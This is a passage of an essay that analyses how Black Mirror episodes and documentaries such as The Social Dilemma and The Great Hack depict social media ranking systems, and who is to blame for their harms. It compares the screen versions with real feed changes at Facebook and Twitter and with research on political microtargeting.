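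Much of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit, a commercial score run by Ant Financial, the payments firm spun out of Alibaba. Scores ranged from 350 to 950, high scorers could rent cars without a deposit, and a user's score depended partly on their friends' scores. The scheme resembles Pelican Cove in these ways, but users opted in, the score drew on data such as shopping habits instead of strangers' opinions, and it was never part of the official system, as WIRED UK's *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* (2022) points out.

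The official blacklists can keep people off planes, as Lacie's score does, but they punish people for breaking the law, not for accidents like bumping into someone with a drink. By December 2023, officials had heavily changed or closed many of the local programs, according to The Wire China (2023), and in 2026 the consultancy MS Advisory still found no unified score for individuals.

Surveillance in China is still a concern, as MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* notes that other programs are more invasive and face fewer limits than the social credit system. Brooker thought the Chinese version was more sinister than his own because a central government does the assessing. He too was picturing a central score, but he had noticed the right difference, since in "Nosedive" Lacie and her neighbors and colleagues rate one another.

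### Who is to blame when nobody owns the app

In "Nosedive," people rate each other, which is different from ordering a feed. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) also distinguishes the role scores play in reputation systems from their role in recommender systems. Lacie has a single public score, unlike a post on X, and she usually knows who has just lowered it. She scrolls through Naomi's posts, but nobody asks why the app is showing them to her.

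An early draft was closer to how engagement-driven feeds work. It ended with Lacie's outburst at a work presentation going viral and making her famous. In the finished episode, she threatens to behead a doll at a wedding and goes to jail, because the rating system counts only approval. A feed that also counted replies sent in disgust would probably promote the outburst.

The episode is much better at showing diffuse harm. Each driver who marks Lacie down does something small and spiteful and then forgets it, and none of them set out to strand her. *Black Mirror’s Nosedive as a new Panopticon*, a scholarly chapter, uses the term "interveillance" for people monitoring each other without needing a guard.

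Still, somebody must have set the cutoff for the flight at 4.2 and given security the power to take off a whole point, the largest single loss in Lacie's fall. These decisions resemble the ones people at X make when they set weights, but the writers never show who made them or who owns the system. Robinson noticed that the app has no competitor and that customers can't rate an airline or a car-rental firm.

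The episode keeps the rating system's owners out of sight, and many viewers blamed the users. Sancto (2016), in *Black Mirror ‘Nosedive’ review*, wrote of a new generation of narcissists. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror returns, please swipe right* lamented another world where technology lets people indulge their shallowest impulses, and Gizmodo's *Social media makes you fake* read the episode's lesson as that nothing is more freeing than to stop caring what others think. Loftus, in *What Black Mirror Misses About Social Media*, objected that the episode flatters people who scold social media users and ignores what people gain from being online.

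This reading fits the ending, where Lacie becomes happy as soon as she stops trying to please anyone, but it fits the rest of the plot badly. Chapman (2021), in *A Solid Popularity Arc*, stresses that one metric determines Lacie's job prospects and her credit, and reads her fall as a picture of how quickly people can lose their footing in a modern economy. Lacie is vain and wants the man in the hologram, but Chester needs his score to get into his office, and caring about it is no more vain than caring about a paycheck. Susan stopped caring about her score only after her husband was denied treatment because his was a tenth of a star too low.

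## 2016 to 2019: Hated in the Nation and Smithereens show makers who have lost control

"Hated in the Nation" was released with "Nosedive" on October 21, 2016, and is the last episode of the same series of *Black Mirror*. Here too, people use their phones to judge strangers, and most don't mean much by it. But one man has connected their judgments to a weapon, and the company that built it can't regain control of it. In "Smithereens" (2019), also written by Brooker, a social media founder has lost control of his product too. He says he can't stop his own staff from making it more addictive.

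### How a hashtag kills people

The killings begin as a game on Twitter. Automated accounts spread a short video with four rules; Fresh Air's *'Black Mirror' Creator Dramatizes Our Worst Nightmares About Technology* (2016) includes a clip of them. Players pick a target, then post the person's name and photo with the hashtag #DeathTo. The most popular target dies after five in the afternoon, and the count starts again at midnight.

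Jo Powers, a columnist hated for her latest article, dies first. Tusk, a rapper who insulted a young fan on television, dies next, followed by Clara Meades, whose offense was a disrespectful photo at a war memorial.

Robot bees kill the victims. A company named Granular built them to pollinate plants because real bees have almost died out. Garrett Scholes, a former employee, has hijacked the swarm and sends a bee into each victim's brain, where it causes unbearable pain. The bees find their victims by facial recognition, which they have because the government paid for them on condition that it could use them to watch the public.

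Scholes's real targets are the voters. He leaves a hard drive for the police to find, containing a list of the phones of everyone who has used the hashtag. Karin Parke, the lead detective, guesses what the list is for and begs her colleagues not to touch the system. Shaun Li of the National Crime Agency forces a shutdown anyway. The bees switch off briefly, then kill all 387,036 people on the list. One of them is a policeman who had posted #DeathTo with Scholes's own name, hoping to provoke him.

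### What each party supplied

Only Scholes intends a massacre. His flatmate, Tess Wallander, attempted suicide after one of her posts drew mass abuse, and he wants people to face the consequences of what they say online. Without him, #DeathTo would be just another abusive hashtag. Because the deaths depend on one man's intent, they are a poor example of diffuse harm, unlike the abuse that nearly killed Wallander.

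The crowd supplies the names. A primary school teacher who used the hashtag against Powers tells the police that she thought it was a harmless game. The count, like an engagement score, doesn't distinguish her post from a sincere death threat. She could also point out that her vote changed nothing. If Meades is 1,000 posts ahead, removing one still leaves Meades at the top.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered that defense with an example of a crowd on a beach who all let a swimmer drown. No one bystander's failure decides whether the swimmer drowns, but each had a duty to try to help, so each is to blame. The teacher can still plead that she didn't know the deaths were real, but later voters can't, because the news has reported it by the time the hashtag's users put the Chancellor of the Exchequer in first place. Scholes ignores this difference and punishes every voter the same way.

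Twitter supplies the hashtag and a public running total, which draws in more players by showing them what is popular. No important character represents Twitter, but Granular has an anxious engineer, Rasmus Sjoberg, who loses control of his bees. The state provides the money and the facial recognition, and Li eventually triggers the attack.

Sjoberg's loss of control is simple because somebody else has taken over his bees, and they would go back to pollinating flowers if he regained control. Regaining control would not fix a feed that makes people miserable while working as its engineers designed it.

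Brooker had been the target of an angry crowd himself. In 2004 he ended a Guardian column with a joke wishing someone would assassinate George W. Bush, and he received threats by what he described to the BBC as "good old-fashioned email". He told Fresh Air that it felt like an ominous cloud of invisible people who hated him, and that such crowds move on to someone else the next day while the target is still reeling. He noticed social media becoming more toxic around 2013.

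Brooker was less sure what anyone should do about it. One of his characters says there is no cure for the internet, and he agreed, adding that a cure for the printing press would have been a tragedy. He told the BBC that people would eventually work out a code of conduct without legislation. When another interviewer asked whether policing Twitter was the solution, he said he didn't know and found it hard to see how to make people more accountable without involving the law.

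### A hostage, an intern and a founder

"Smithereens" has no invented technology and takes place in 2018, a year before its release. Chris Gillhaney (Andrew Scott) drives for a ride-hailing app and waits every day outside the London office of Smithereen, a company much like Twitter. When he gets a passenger who works there, he pulls a gun on him, but the passenger, Jaden, turns out to be an intern. Police chase the car into a field, and Chris says he will speak only to the founder, Billy Bauer (Topher Grace), who is on a silent retreat in Utah.

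Three years earlier, Chris was driving home at night with his fiancée, Tamsin, asleep beside him. He got bored, glanced at a notification about a dog photo, and crashed. Everyone blamed the other driver because he had been drinking, and Chris never corrected them. According to Den of Geek's *Black Mirror season 5*, Brooker thought of this twist almost last. He had started with Hayley, a minor character trying to get into her dead daughter's social media account.

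Refinery29's *Black Mirror Season 5, Episode 2 Recap* (2019) describes how a chain of events that nobody plans nearly turns the standoff deadly. Smithereen's staff secretly listen through Chris's phone, hear him assure Jaden that the gun is fake, and tell the police. Two teenagers hanging around the field overhear the officers and post the news on Smithereen. Chris sees the police edging closer, checks the app, reads the post and fires into the air to prove that the gun is real. A police sniper then shoots at him and misses. The staff and the officers were trying to end the siege, and the teenagers only wanted to be first with the news. The sequence lasts only a few minutes, but it portrays diffuse harm much better than the killer bees do.

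### "Nothing I can do"

TV Insider's *‘Black Mirror’ Holds Viewers Hostage in ‘Smithereens’ (RECAP)* recounts that Bauer begins the call by reciting the company's talking points, until Chris shouts at him to talk like a human being. Bauer then hears about the crash and breaks down. Kleinman's *'Black Mirror' Season 5, Episode 2 “Smithereens” Says What Zuckerberg Won't* transcribes most of his speech. Bauer says the company had to keep optimizing and keeping people engaged, until the product was like a crack pipe, or a Las Vegas casino with its doors sealed. He says a whole department works to keep it that way and has "dopamine targets" to meet. "There's nothing I can do to stop it," he tells Chris. He calls himself a frontman and says he is quitting.

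An app can't measure dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. A real department of this kind would have targets for engagement, such as minutes per day or how often people open the app, and would run A/B tests to reach them. So the speech is a fair account of how a company can push a product somewhere its founder didn't plan, one successful test at a time. It is a much weaker account of why he can't stop, because in most companies whoever sets a department's targets answers to the chief executive.

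The episode gives reasons to doubt Bauer. Minutes before his confession, his chief operating officer and an FBI agent both told him not to call Chris. According to Rice Media, a Singaporean magazine, he then typed something to invoke "God-mode" on his computer and had Chris's private number at once. (Uber's staff had a real tool called God View, which showed them where riders were.) After the confession, he offers Chris a favor, and Chris asks him to get Hayley the password to her daughter's account. Bauer gets the password, even though the account is with a different company.

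Looking up a phone number, unlike rebuilding a product, costs the company no revenue and won't draw objections from investors. Bauer may mean that his board would remove him if he made Smithereen less absorbing. That would be easier to believe of some founders than others. Jack Dorsey owned only about 2% of Twitter, and in 2020 an investment fund tried to have him replaced. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Facebook's parent company, so nobody can dismiss him. Bauer's claim depends on how much of Smithereen he owns, which the script never mentions.

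Brooker wrote Bauer as sincere. In Gorton's *Charlie Brooker* (2019), he describes a man who sees himself as a liberal hippie and is struggling to run something that "morphed into something he didn't quite see coming". He took the idea for Bauer's retreat from Dorsey, who had tweeted about ten days of silent meditation and received replies complaining that Twitter was full of Nazis. Grace, who plays Bauer, was more suspicious of him. Asked in TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’: How Topher Grace Traveled Into the Past for ‘Smithereens’* why Bauer takes the call, he said that men like this understand publicity, and added that Bauer believes in his own crisis, whether or not it is real.

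Kleinman calls Bauer the tech CEO we need because he admits what real ones won't. Chris cuts Bauer's lament short, since he didn't take a hostage to hear about a billionaire's troubles. That seems the right response, because Bauer takes credit for his remorse but attributes the decisions to an unnamed department. Brooker told Shepherd in *Charlie Brooker interview* (2019) that his stories are "not warnings" and that technological progress is inevitable, which is uncomfortably close to what Bauer believes.

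### What real insiders admitted

Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, made the best-known real confession at a public event in November 2017. He said that he, Zuckerberg, Instagram's Kevin Systrom and others had consciously understood that they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Gorton quotes his next sentence, "And we did it anyway." Unlike Bauer, who says that his product became something he never meant, Parker said that he and the others had intended theirs to work this way from the start.

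Parker isn't an ideal source on what feeds do, because he stepped down as Facebook's president in 2005, a year before it launched its News Feed. He was describing the company's early aim of taking up as much of people's time as possible, and he knew about later ranking only second-hand.

Chamath Palihapitiya, who ran user growth at Facebook until 2011, came closer to Bauer's tone. In the same month, he told students at Stanford that he felt "tremendous guilt". He said that he and his colleagues had told themselves there would be no bad unintended consequences, but in the back of their minds they suspected otherwise. After a video of the talk spread, he wrote that he thought Facebook was a force for good.

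Bauer's closest real counterpart may be Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. He told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that when he watched mobs use it, he thought he might have handed a four-year-old a loaded weapon. He was admitting that he had not foreseen the harm, and he could no longer change the button because he had left the company.

This kind of regret became familiar enough that *The Social Dilemma* could spend much of its running time on interviews with former insiders. Hardly any of them were still in charge of the products they regretted. Bauer is the least realistic part of *Smithereens* because he confesses while he is still chief executive.

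### Two feeds that changed within days

People in charge of a feed have shown that they can change it quickly. In the days after the US election of November 3, 2020, Facebook employees warned Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. The New York Times reported that he agreed to an emergency change. Engineers gave much more weight to Facebook's existing secret quality score for news publishers, which normally had a small effect on ranking. This made CNN, NPR and the Times more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees asked if the company could keep the nicer feed. Executives said the change had always been temporary, and it had ended by mid-December. Facebook brought back some of its emergency measures after the attack on the Capitol on January 6.

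The same report describes an earlier experiment that partly explains the reluctance. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict the answers, and moved the "bad" posts down. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker version, which left more of those posts in the feed and didn't reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it. A department with targets had behaved much as Bauer says his does, but executives had chosen those targets and approved the result.

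Elon Musk's case is cruder. On the night of the Super Bowl in February 2023, one of his tweets drew about 9 million views, while one by President Biden drew 29 million. According to the newsletter Platformer, Musk flew back to San Francisco and demanded an explanation, about eighty people worked on the problem, and by the next afternoon Twitter's code was multiplying the score of his posts by 1,000. That multiplier raises a score of 0.01 to 10, eight times the score of the school complaint in the opening worked example. Many users who opened Twitter that day saw little but Musk's posts. He joked about it at first and later denied that his posts had received an unusual boost.

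If Platformer's report is right, an owner can get a simple change to a ranking system made in a day. Pushing up known publishers, or one famous account, only requires a list and a larger number. Neither case shows that an owner can get any result that quickly. "Make the feed good for teenagers" is a much harder instruction, because engineers have no list of what is good for teenagers.

### Control without foresight

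Bauer's speech conflates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. "It wasn't supposed to be like this" is about whether he knew what his choices would lead to, and "Nothing I can do" is about whether he can change the settings now.

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor exchanges between friends and family, and warned investors and users that people might spend less time on the site. To do this, engineers gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents in which Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties had responded by posting angrier material, because it drew comments and reshares. Zuckerberg had full control of the weights, but their effect depended on how thousands of strangers would respond, which Facebook failed to foresee.

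That excuse no longer held by 2020, because Zuckerberg's staff had told him about the problem and proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts its model predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to everything if it would noticeably reduce the interactions he had set out to increase. Juries later had to consider what companies knew and when.

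An owner can also control a system without knowing what is in it. When Twitter published some of its code in March 2023, readers found labels that marked whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics. Musk, who had owned the company for five months, said he was hearing about them for the first time.

Bauer can't claim that kind of ignorance, since he knows about the department and its targets. He may not have foreseen them when he founded the company, but it takes little foresight to anticipate a crash like the one that killed Tamsin. Nobody has to predict a crowd's behavior to see that a phone shouldn't buzz about a dog photo while its owner is driving. In 2017 Apple added an iPhone setting that silences notifications when the phone detects that it is in a moving car. Chris, who has had three years to think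 about the crash, tells Bauer to treat his story as user feedback and use it in the next update.

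## 2020: The Social Dilemma turns the feed into three men in a control room

In *The Social Dilemma*, real former insiders make the kind of confession that Brooker wrote for Bauer. Jeff Orlowski's documentary opened at Sundance in January 2020, and Netflix released it on September 9. Between interviews with people who built parts of Facebook, Google, Twitter and other services, actors play a family whose teenage son, Ben (Skyler Gisondo), can't leave his phone alone. In other acted scenes, set in a control room behind Ben's screen, Vincent Kartheiser plays three artificial intelligences (AIs) that choose what Ben will see.

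The three men are Engagement, Growth and Advertising. They match the goals that Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and the film's main interviewee, describes on camera. He says many tech companies want to keep people scrolling, bring them back along with their friends, and make as much money as possible from ads in the meantime.

Ben's sister Isla is 11 and miserable about how she looks online. His older sister Cass has no phone and lectures the others about theirs. Each of them struggles with a different part of the problem, co-writer Vickie Curtis explains in TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*. The filmmakers chose a family to reach the broadest possible audience, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), a podcast page from the organization Harris co-founded.

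### Inside Out, but for a phone

Orlowski's two previous documentaries, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, were about climate change. For the first, he and a friend spent a summer camped beside a glacier, waiting for a huge piece to break off. He couldn't film a ranking system that way. In Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, he says one question driving him was how to help the public think about "the invisible stuff" on the other side of the screen.

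Curtis recalls in Connecticut College's *The Social Dilemma*, a public conversation edited by Martin (2021), that personifying the algorithms was Orlowski's original idea. The writers liked it partly for a practical reason. They had hours of experts talking, and Curtis says "that's not what cinema is for".

The team often referred to *Inside Out*, the 2015 Pixar film in which five emotions run a girl's mind from a control room, and wanted "to do that for the phone", Orlowski says in Filmmaker's *Human Experience is the New Fossil Fuel*. Unlike Pixar's emotions, who adore the girl they live in, Ben's three operators serve the company. Another model was *The Big Short*, which interrupts its story of the 2008 financial crash to have someone explain a financial product to the camera. Orlowski told an audience of bankers that he wanted to do the reverse and interrupt the experts with drama, in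 Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021). He asked about algorithms, "What's the visual metaphor for that?"

Fitting the drama to the interviews took a long time because every new interview changed the structure the drama had to follow. Once the team had a full script, a local artist storyboarded it and the editors cut the drawings into the documentary, with staff reading descriptions of the action. This gave the writers a rough version of the whole film to watch and revise. In Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, Orlowski says they were still changing scenes during the shoot. Davis Coombe edited and co-wrote the film, and Television Academy's *Davis Coombe* lists an Emmy for each job.

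The crew shot the dramatized scenes in November 2019, two months before Sundance. Jonathan Pope, who photographed them, describes the work in *Behrens, Pope on Lensing the Emmy-Nominated Doc 'The Social Dilemma'* (Morris, 2021). He used anamorphic lenses, which give a widescreen picture a distinctive look, so that viewers could always tell these scenes from the interviews. The crew filmed the family scenes in Colorado while the production designer prepared the control room in Los Angeles.

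Pope filmed Kartheiser in all three roles with a motion-control rig, a robotic camera mount that repeats a movement exactly, so that they could appear together in one moving shot. Kartheiser played each part in turn and timed his replies to himself from memory. Body doubles stood in when only one face was visible. To create the flashing world outside the room's window, Pope tried Christmas lights, then eight programmable LED tubes, and finally used about forty tubes.

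### A hologram, a hallway and an auction

The control room first appears after Aza Raskin, a designer who used to work at Mozilla, explains that Facebook has no interest in giving up people's data and uses it to build models that predict what they will do. One of the men then observes that Ben is scrolling more slowly and nearing the end of his average session (full transcript, Scraps from the Loft, 2020). They cut back on ads and on posts from friends and family, try a video of the year's "most epic fails", and find that it works. They show him a sneaker ad before the next video.

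The men are watching a hologram of Ben. The filmmakers say in The Social Dilemma's *FAQ* that it represents the digital model each big platform has of each user. They add that a 2016 ProPublica report found about 29,000 criteria for every Facebook user. This overstates the finding, since ProPublica was counting the categories Facebook offered to advertisers, most of which wouldn't apply to any one person. A record of what Ben watched, liked and skipped would be enough for this scene.

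Reducing the proportion of ads makes commercial sense. Suppose Ben will look at 100 posts if one in ten is an ad, but gives up after 40 if one in five is. He sees ten ads in the first case and only eight in the second.

In the next scene, Ben's friends at school are urging him to talk to Rebecca, a girl he likes. The men see from his calendar that he is on a break and send a notification that his friend Tyler has just joined, with a suggestion to wave. They follow it with a post from Rebecca, because GPS shows that she is nearby, and Ben looks at his phone.

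Then Advertising announces that Ben is "primed for an ad" and holds an auction. The advertiser of a hair wax called Deep Fade outbids 467 others and pays 3.262 cents for an impression, or one showing of an ad to one person. Advertisers usually quote prices per thousand impressions, which here would be $32.62.

Platforms really do auction impressions one at a time. Advertisers set their budgets and targets in advance, and software works out the bids. On Facebook, the highest bid doesn't always win, because the result also depends on how likely the person is to respond. If Deep Fade offers 50 cents for a click and Ben has a 4% chance of clicking, showing him the ad is worth 2 cents. If a shoe company offers a dollar but Ben has a 1% chance of clicking, its ad is worth 1 cent and loses. The real calculation also includes a score for the ad's quality. The predictions about Ben therefore affect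 which ads he sees as well as which posts.

In class, Ben comments on Rebecca's post and she starts to reply. "Activating ellipsis," one of the men says, and the three dots that show someone is typing appear on Ben's phone so that he won't leave. When he hesitates over his own reply, they offer him emojis. He picks the fire, though one of the men was rooting for the eggplant.

### Getting Ben back

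At dinner, Ben's mother locks everyone's phones in a plastic container with a timer. The writers based this on Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetization, who bought one to keep himself off his phone. Isla smashes the family's container open and cracks Ben's screen. His mother offers to pay for a new screen if he can go a week without the phone.

In the control room, the three men panic. Growth wonders if he overwhelmed Ben with friends and family, and someone else suggests it was all the ads. They switch to "resurrection mode". The term is close to real jargon, since growth teams count people who return after a lapse as resurrected users.

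Growth compares Ben with his "psychometric doppelgangers", 13,694 people in his region who behave just like him. Engagement calculates a 62.3% chance that videos from a political movement called the Extreme Center will engage him in the long term, but thinks that isn't good enough to lead with. Tagged photos, invitations and even a message from Rebecca have failed. Then Growth thinks of another user, Ana. Ben liked all her posts for months and then stopped completely. Growth calculates a 92.3% chance that a notification about her will bring him back, and Engagement suggests mentioning her new friend too.

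Ben reads that his former girlfriend, Ana, is seeing someone else, and he is back on his phone. This is the cruelest scene in the control room and also one of the more accurate. The men never mention a breakup, but they have a record of likes that suddenly ended. A real system could use such a record to predict that Ben will open a notification about Ana, without needing any representation of heartbreak. The probability the film gives is unrealistically high, since people ignore most notifications and lapsed users are harder to reach than most.

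The men also sensibly keep the two percentages separate. One is the estimated chance that Ben will come back and the other is the chance that he will stay, and a notification that brings him back may do nothing to keep him there.

While they celebrate, Growth asks whether the others ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben. Engagement and Advertising both say no, and Growth chuckles. A ranking formula with no measure of Ben's welfare can't refuse to consider it the way people at a company can. Facebook's executives had seen the answer to a similar question when they settled for the weaker limit on posts that were "bad for the world".

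### The Extreme Center

Ben starts skipping soccer practice to watch an Extreme Center vlogger. When Rebecca invites him for a snack before practice, he barely looks up. Orlowski's writers gave the movement hardly any policies and a name that isn't tied to either party. The vlogger mainly insists that both sides are lying.

The men are delighted with the results. Engagement calls the videos "brilliant", and Growth has another vlogger lined up. Advertising sells Ben's next ad impression to a weapons manufacturer, which outbids 839 others and pays 4.35 cents, a third more than the hair wax company paid. Facebook's rules forbid ads that sell weapons, so the filmmakers probably chose this buyer to frighten the audience. The men also promote rallies near Ben's home. He goes to one, it turns violent, and police arrest him and Cass, who has come to fetch him.

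In the film, Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says that the algorithm looks for a few powerful "rabbit holes", finds the one closest to a viewer's interests, and recommends it repeatedly once the viewer starts watching. A system trained to increase watch time could produce this pattern without any category for extremism. The film presents Ben's path with more certainty than later research supports, and real feeds may not often take people that far.

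After the arrest, the men keep working. One proposes the Flat Earth Football Club, but Engagement warns against showing Ben sports updates because he doesn't engage with them. Ben had a soccer team at the start of the film. This is a good joke about training data, because the system helped change his habits and now treats the result as his taste.

Near the end, the men's voices distort, the three merge into one, and the hologram turns into a real Ben, while Harris says that people can demand not to be "treated as an extractable resource". The remaining AI looks at Ben, sighs, and says hello.

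### How close the scenes come

| Scene | Real process | Where the scene departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The hologram | Software stores Ben's actions and estimates what he will do next | The record has no body, and nobody stands watching it |
| The typing dots | The app shows when the other person is writing | A designer chose this for every user, long before Ben started typing |
| The ad auctions | Software compares automatic bids for one impression | There is no auctioneer, and the buyer gets a showing of an ad, not Ben |
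| The notification about Ana | A model estimates which alert will bring back a lapsed user | The estimate requires no knowledge of jealousy |
| The Extreme Center videos | Recommendations follow what Ben and similar viewers kept watching | Nobody judges the videos or makes plans for Ben |
| The merging | A ranking formula combines several predictions in one score | Software doesn't wake up and recognize a person |

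The merged figure is closer than the three men to a weighted sum like the one X uses, at least until he speaks. Advertising usually has its own software, so a fully accurate control room might need two characters who rarely talk to each other, one for the feed and one for ads.

The men's conversation also combines events that happen on very different timescales. Someone decided years ago that a messaging app would display typing dots, training a model takes days or weeks, and ranking posts for Ben takes a fraction of a second. In the control room, all of this becomes a live discussion about one boy, so choices that designers made for everybody look like tricks the AIs have just thought of. Elsewhere in the film, Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, gives a better example of a decision made by a person when he asks why an email telling you that a friend has tagged you in a photo doesn't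 include the photo.

No company could assign three men to every user. In the film, Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, describes 2.7 billion people each living in a personal *Truman Show*. Giving each of them three operators would take 8.1 billion people, more than the Earth's population in 2020. Software can produce that many different feeds only because nobody has to think about any of them.

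The men also have feelings, and seem to understand Ben's. They say he "loves" emojis and the Extreme Center, though the evidence shows only that he taps on them. The visual design strengthens this impression. Machine Vision UiB's *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)*, an entry in a research database, notes that the AI appears as real humans and Ben as a hologram. This cleverly shows that a company treats a boy as data, but it also makes the data processing look human.

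Orlowski and Curtis knew that real feeds have no men in a control room. Orlowski told Mizuho's audience that the work is done "not by humans" but by automated algorithms, and Curtis told her college's alumni that the algorithm is "radically indifferent" and doesn't know it is dealing with people. Their interviewees make the same point. Moments after the men panic over Ben's absence, Justin Rosenstein, who helped invent Facebook's like button, says that even talking about "an AI" is just a metaphor. Seibert then explains that people give the computer a goal and the computer learns how to reach it, in ways that no one fully understands.

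An attentive viewer could use these remarks to correct the drama. But in Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity*, a critic doubts that everyone will realize the men are AIs. In AI and Faith's *A Screenwriter and a Computer Scientist Critique The Social Dilemma*, the screenwriter says the men's faces and bodies make the film chilling.

### Doppelgangers and dials

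The doppelgangers are the best explanation in the control room. Many people suspect their phones listen to them, because ads seem to follow their conversations. Orlowski told Mizuho's audience that, from everything he had heard, Facebook and Instagram don't listen and don't need to. He imagined the company knowing that 10,412 people just like his host were talking about Japanese steak knives, and showing the host the knives too.

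Growth's search works the same way. If 8,531 of Ben's 13,694 doppelgangers kept watching Extreme Center videos, Engagement would get his 62.3%. Real systems seldom count lookalikes so literally. A model such as X's Phoenix learns from everyone's behavior and makes similar predictions for people with similar histories. But the scene conveys the important fact that strangers' behavior can reveal something about Ben that he has never told anyone. It also makes his case less personal than the rest of the drama suggests, since thousands of other people presumably get the same videos.

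Having three men instead of one also lets the film show that a platform's goals can conflict, as when they argue about whether the ads drove Ben away. Orlowski doesn't take this very far. Once Ben returns, the three get along well, and the film never shows Advertising pushing for a fifth ad while Engagement asks him to wait.

Someone has to settle such arguments by deciding how much each goal matters relative to the others. Kendall says he and his colleagues at Facebook talked about having dials that Mark Zuckerberg could turn when he wanted more users in Korea or a little more money from ads. The control room has a large console, but nobody tells the men how to set it, so the story leaves out the person who makes that decision. A phone call from an executive asking for more ads would have been enough to include them.

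## 2019 to 2021: Whom The Great Hack, Coded Bias and The Social Dilemma blame

The only villains on screen in *The Social Dilemma* are the three men in the control room. Two documentaries from the same years blame real culprits. Jehane Noujaim and Karim Amer's *The Great Hack*, which Netflix released in July 2019, is about Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook users. Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* opened at Sundance in January 2020, a few days after *The Social Dilemma*. It is about facial recognition and other software used to judge people.

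*The Great Hack* and *Coded Bias* have little to do with feeds. They are worth comparing with Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* because each film starts from a different kind of harm, and blame that fits one kind can be wrong for another.

| | *The Great Hack* | *Coded Bias* | *The Social Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Cambridge Analytica and its executives | Developers, and the police forces, landlords and employers who buy from them | Three fictional AIs on screen, and technology companies in the interviews |
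| Who is harmed | Facebook users and voters | People the software misjudges, especially women with dark skin | Ben and his sister Isla, and then society at large |
| Who exposes it | A professor, a journalist and former employees | A researcher, with tenants and campaigners | Former insiders |
| What the cause is | Data taken without consent, and secret targeting | Unrepresentative data, poor testing and missing rules | A business that sells attention to advertisers |
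| What remedy follows | Legal rights over personal data | Audits, bans and new laws | Regulation, public pressure and fewer notifications |

### A villain with a sales pitch

*The Great Hack* has the cast of a thriller. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to The Great Hack* describes David Carroll, an educator who sued to get his data back, as representing everyone the company exploited. Carole Cadwalladr is the investigating journalist, and Brittany Kaiser is the former executive who talks about what she knows. Alexander Nix, the face of the company, won't cooperate, but the filmmakers have footage of him.

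The wrongdoing began with a personality quiz app that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built for Facebook. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends, so Kogan's app may have gathered it on 87 million people, most of whom had not agreed to this. His company sold data and personality predictions to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, and these eventually covered about 30 million American voters.

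The filmmakers treat this data as a powerful weapon. A speaker in the film says that once everybody has their own reality, "it's relatively easy to manipulate them". Truth on the Market's *Seven Things Netflix's 'The Great Hack' Gets Wrong* (2019) calls this the same puffery that the company used on prospective clients. As evidence, it cites a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who found that campaign contact and advertising persuade very few voters in US general elections.

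Britain's data protection regulator came to a similar view of the company's boasts. Its head, Elizabeth Denham, closed the investigation with a letter to Parliament on October 2, 2020 (ICO, 2020). SCL had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought was probably an exaggeration. One of its consumer databases had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and the personality files had ten on each of 30 million. SCL's analysts mostly used standard, freely available software, and their predictions were probably much less accurate for people who weren't in the training data. Some staff had privately worried about the gap between the company's claims and its work.

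Denham still found plenty of wrongdoing. SCL had handled personal data carelessly, and her office successfully prosecuted it for ignoring an enforcement notice. Facebook paid £500,000. Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running companies after the Insolvency Service found that his firms had offered clients services such as bribery stings and campaigns to discourage voting. One of the film's best scenes is about one such campaign in Trinidad and Tobago.

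On Brexit, she found that the company had made early inquiries and analyzed some membership data from UKIP, the anti-EU party, but was not otherwise involved in the referendum. Several newspapers reported this as clearing the company altogether. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that informed critics had never made the allegation she rejected, and that her letter was limited in scope. At a later House of Commons hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan questioned her about new evidence from Kaiser that seemed to challenge her finding.

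### Does targeting work?

Researchers have tested microtargeting in general, fitting a political message to the traits of the person who will see it, but they can't directly test how Cambridge Analytica affected the 2016 election.

Microtargeting helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose ad A moves half the voters by 8 points and the other half by 4, and ad B does the reverse. Sending everyone ad A moves opinion by 6 points on average, while perfect targeting moves it by 8. If the campaign guesses each voter's type correctly only 60% of the time, the average is 6.4. If ad A works better on both halves, as often happens in real tests, targeting gains nothing.

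Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for individual participants. Messages based on a person's real traits moved opinion by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 3.12 for messages based on false traits and 6.20 for the best untargeted message. Accurate targeting did not differ from either alternative by a statistically significant amount. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that targeted messages had no clear advantage over a generic one, in experiments large enough to detect a gain of 2 points.

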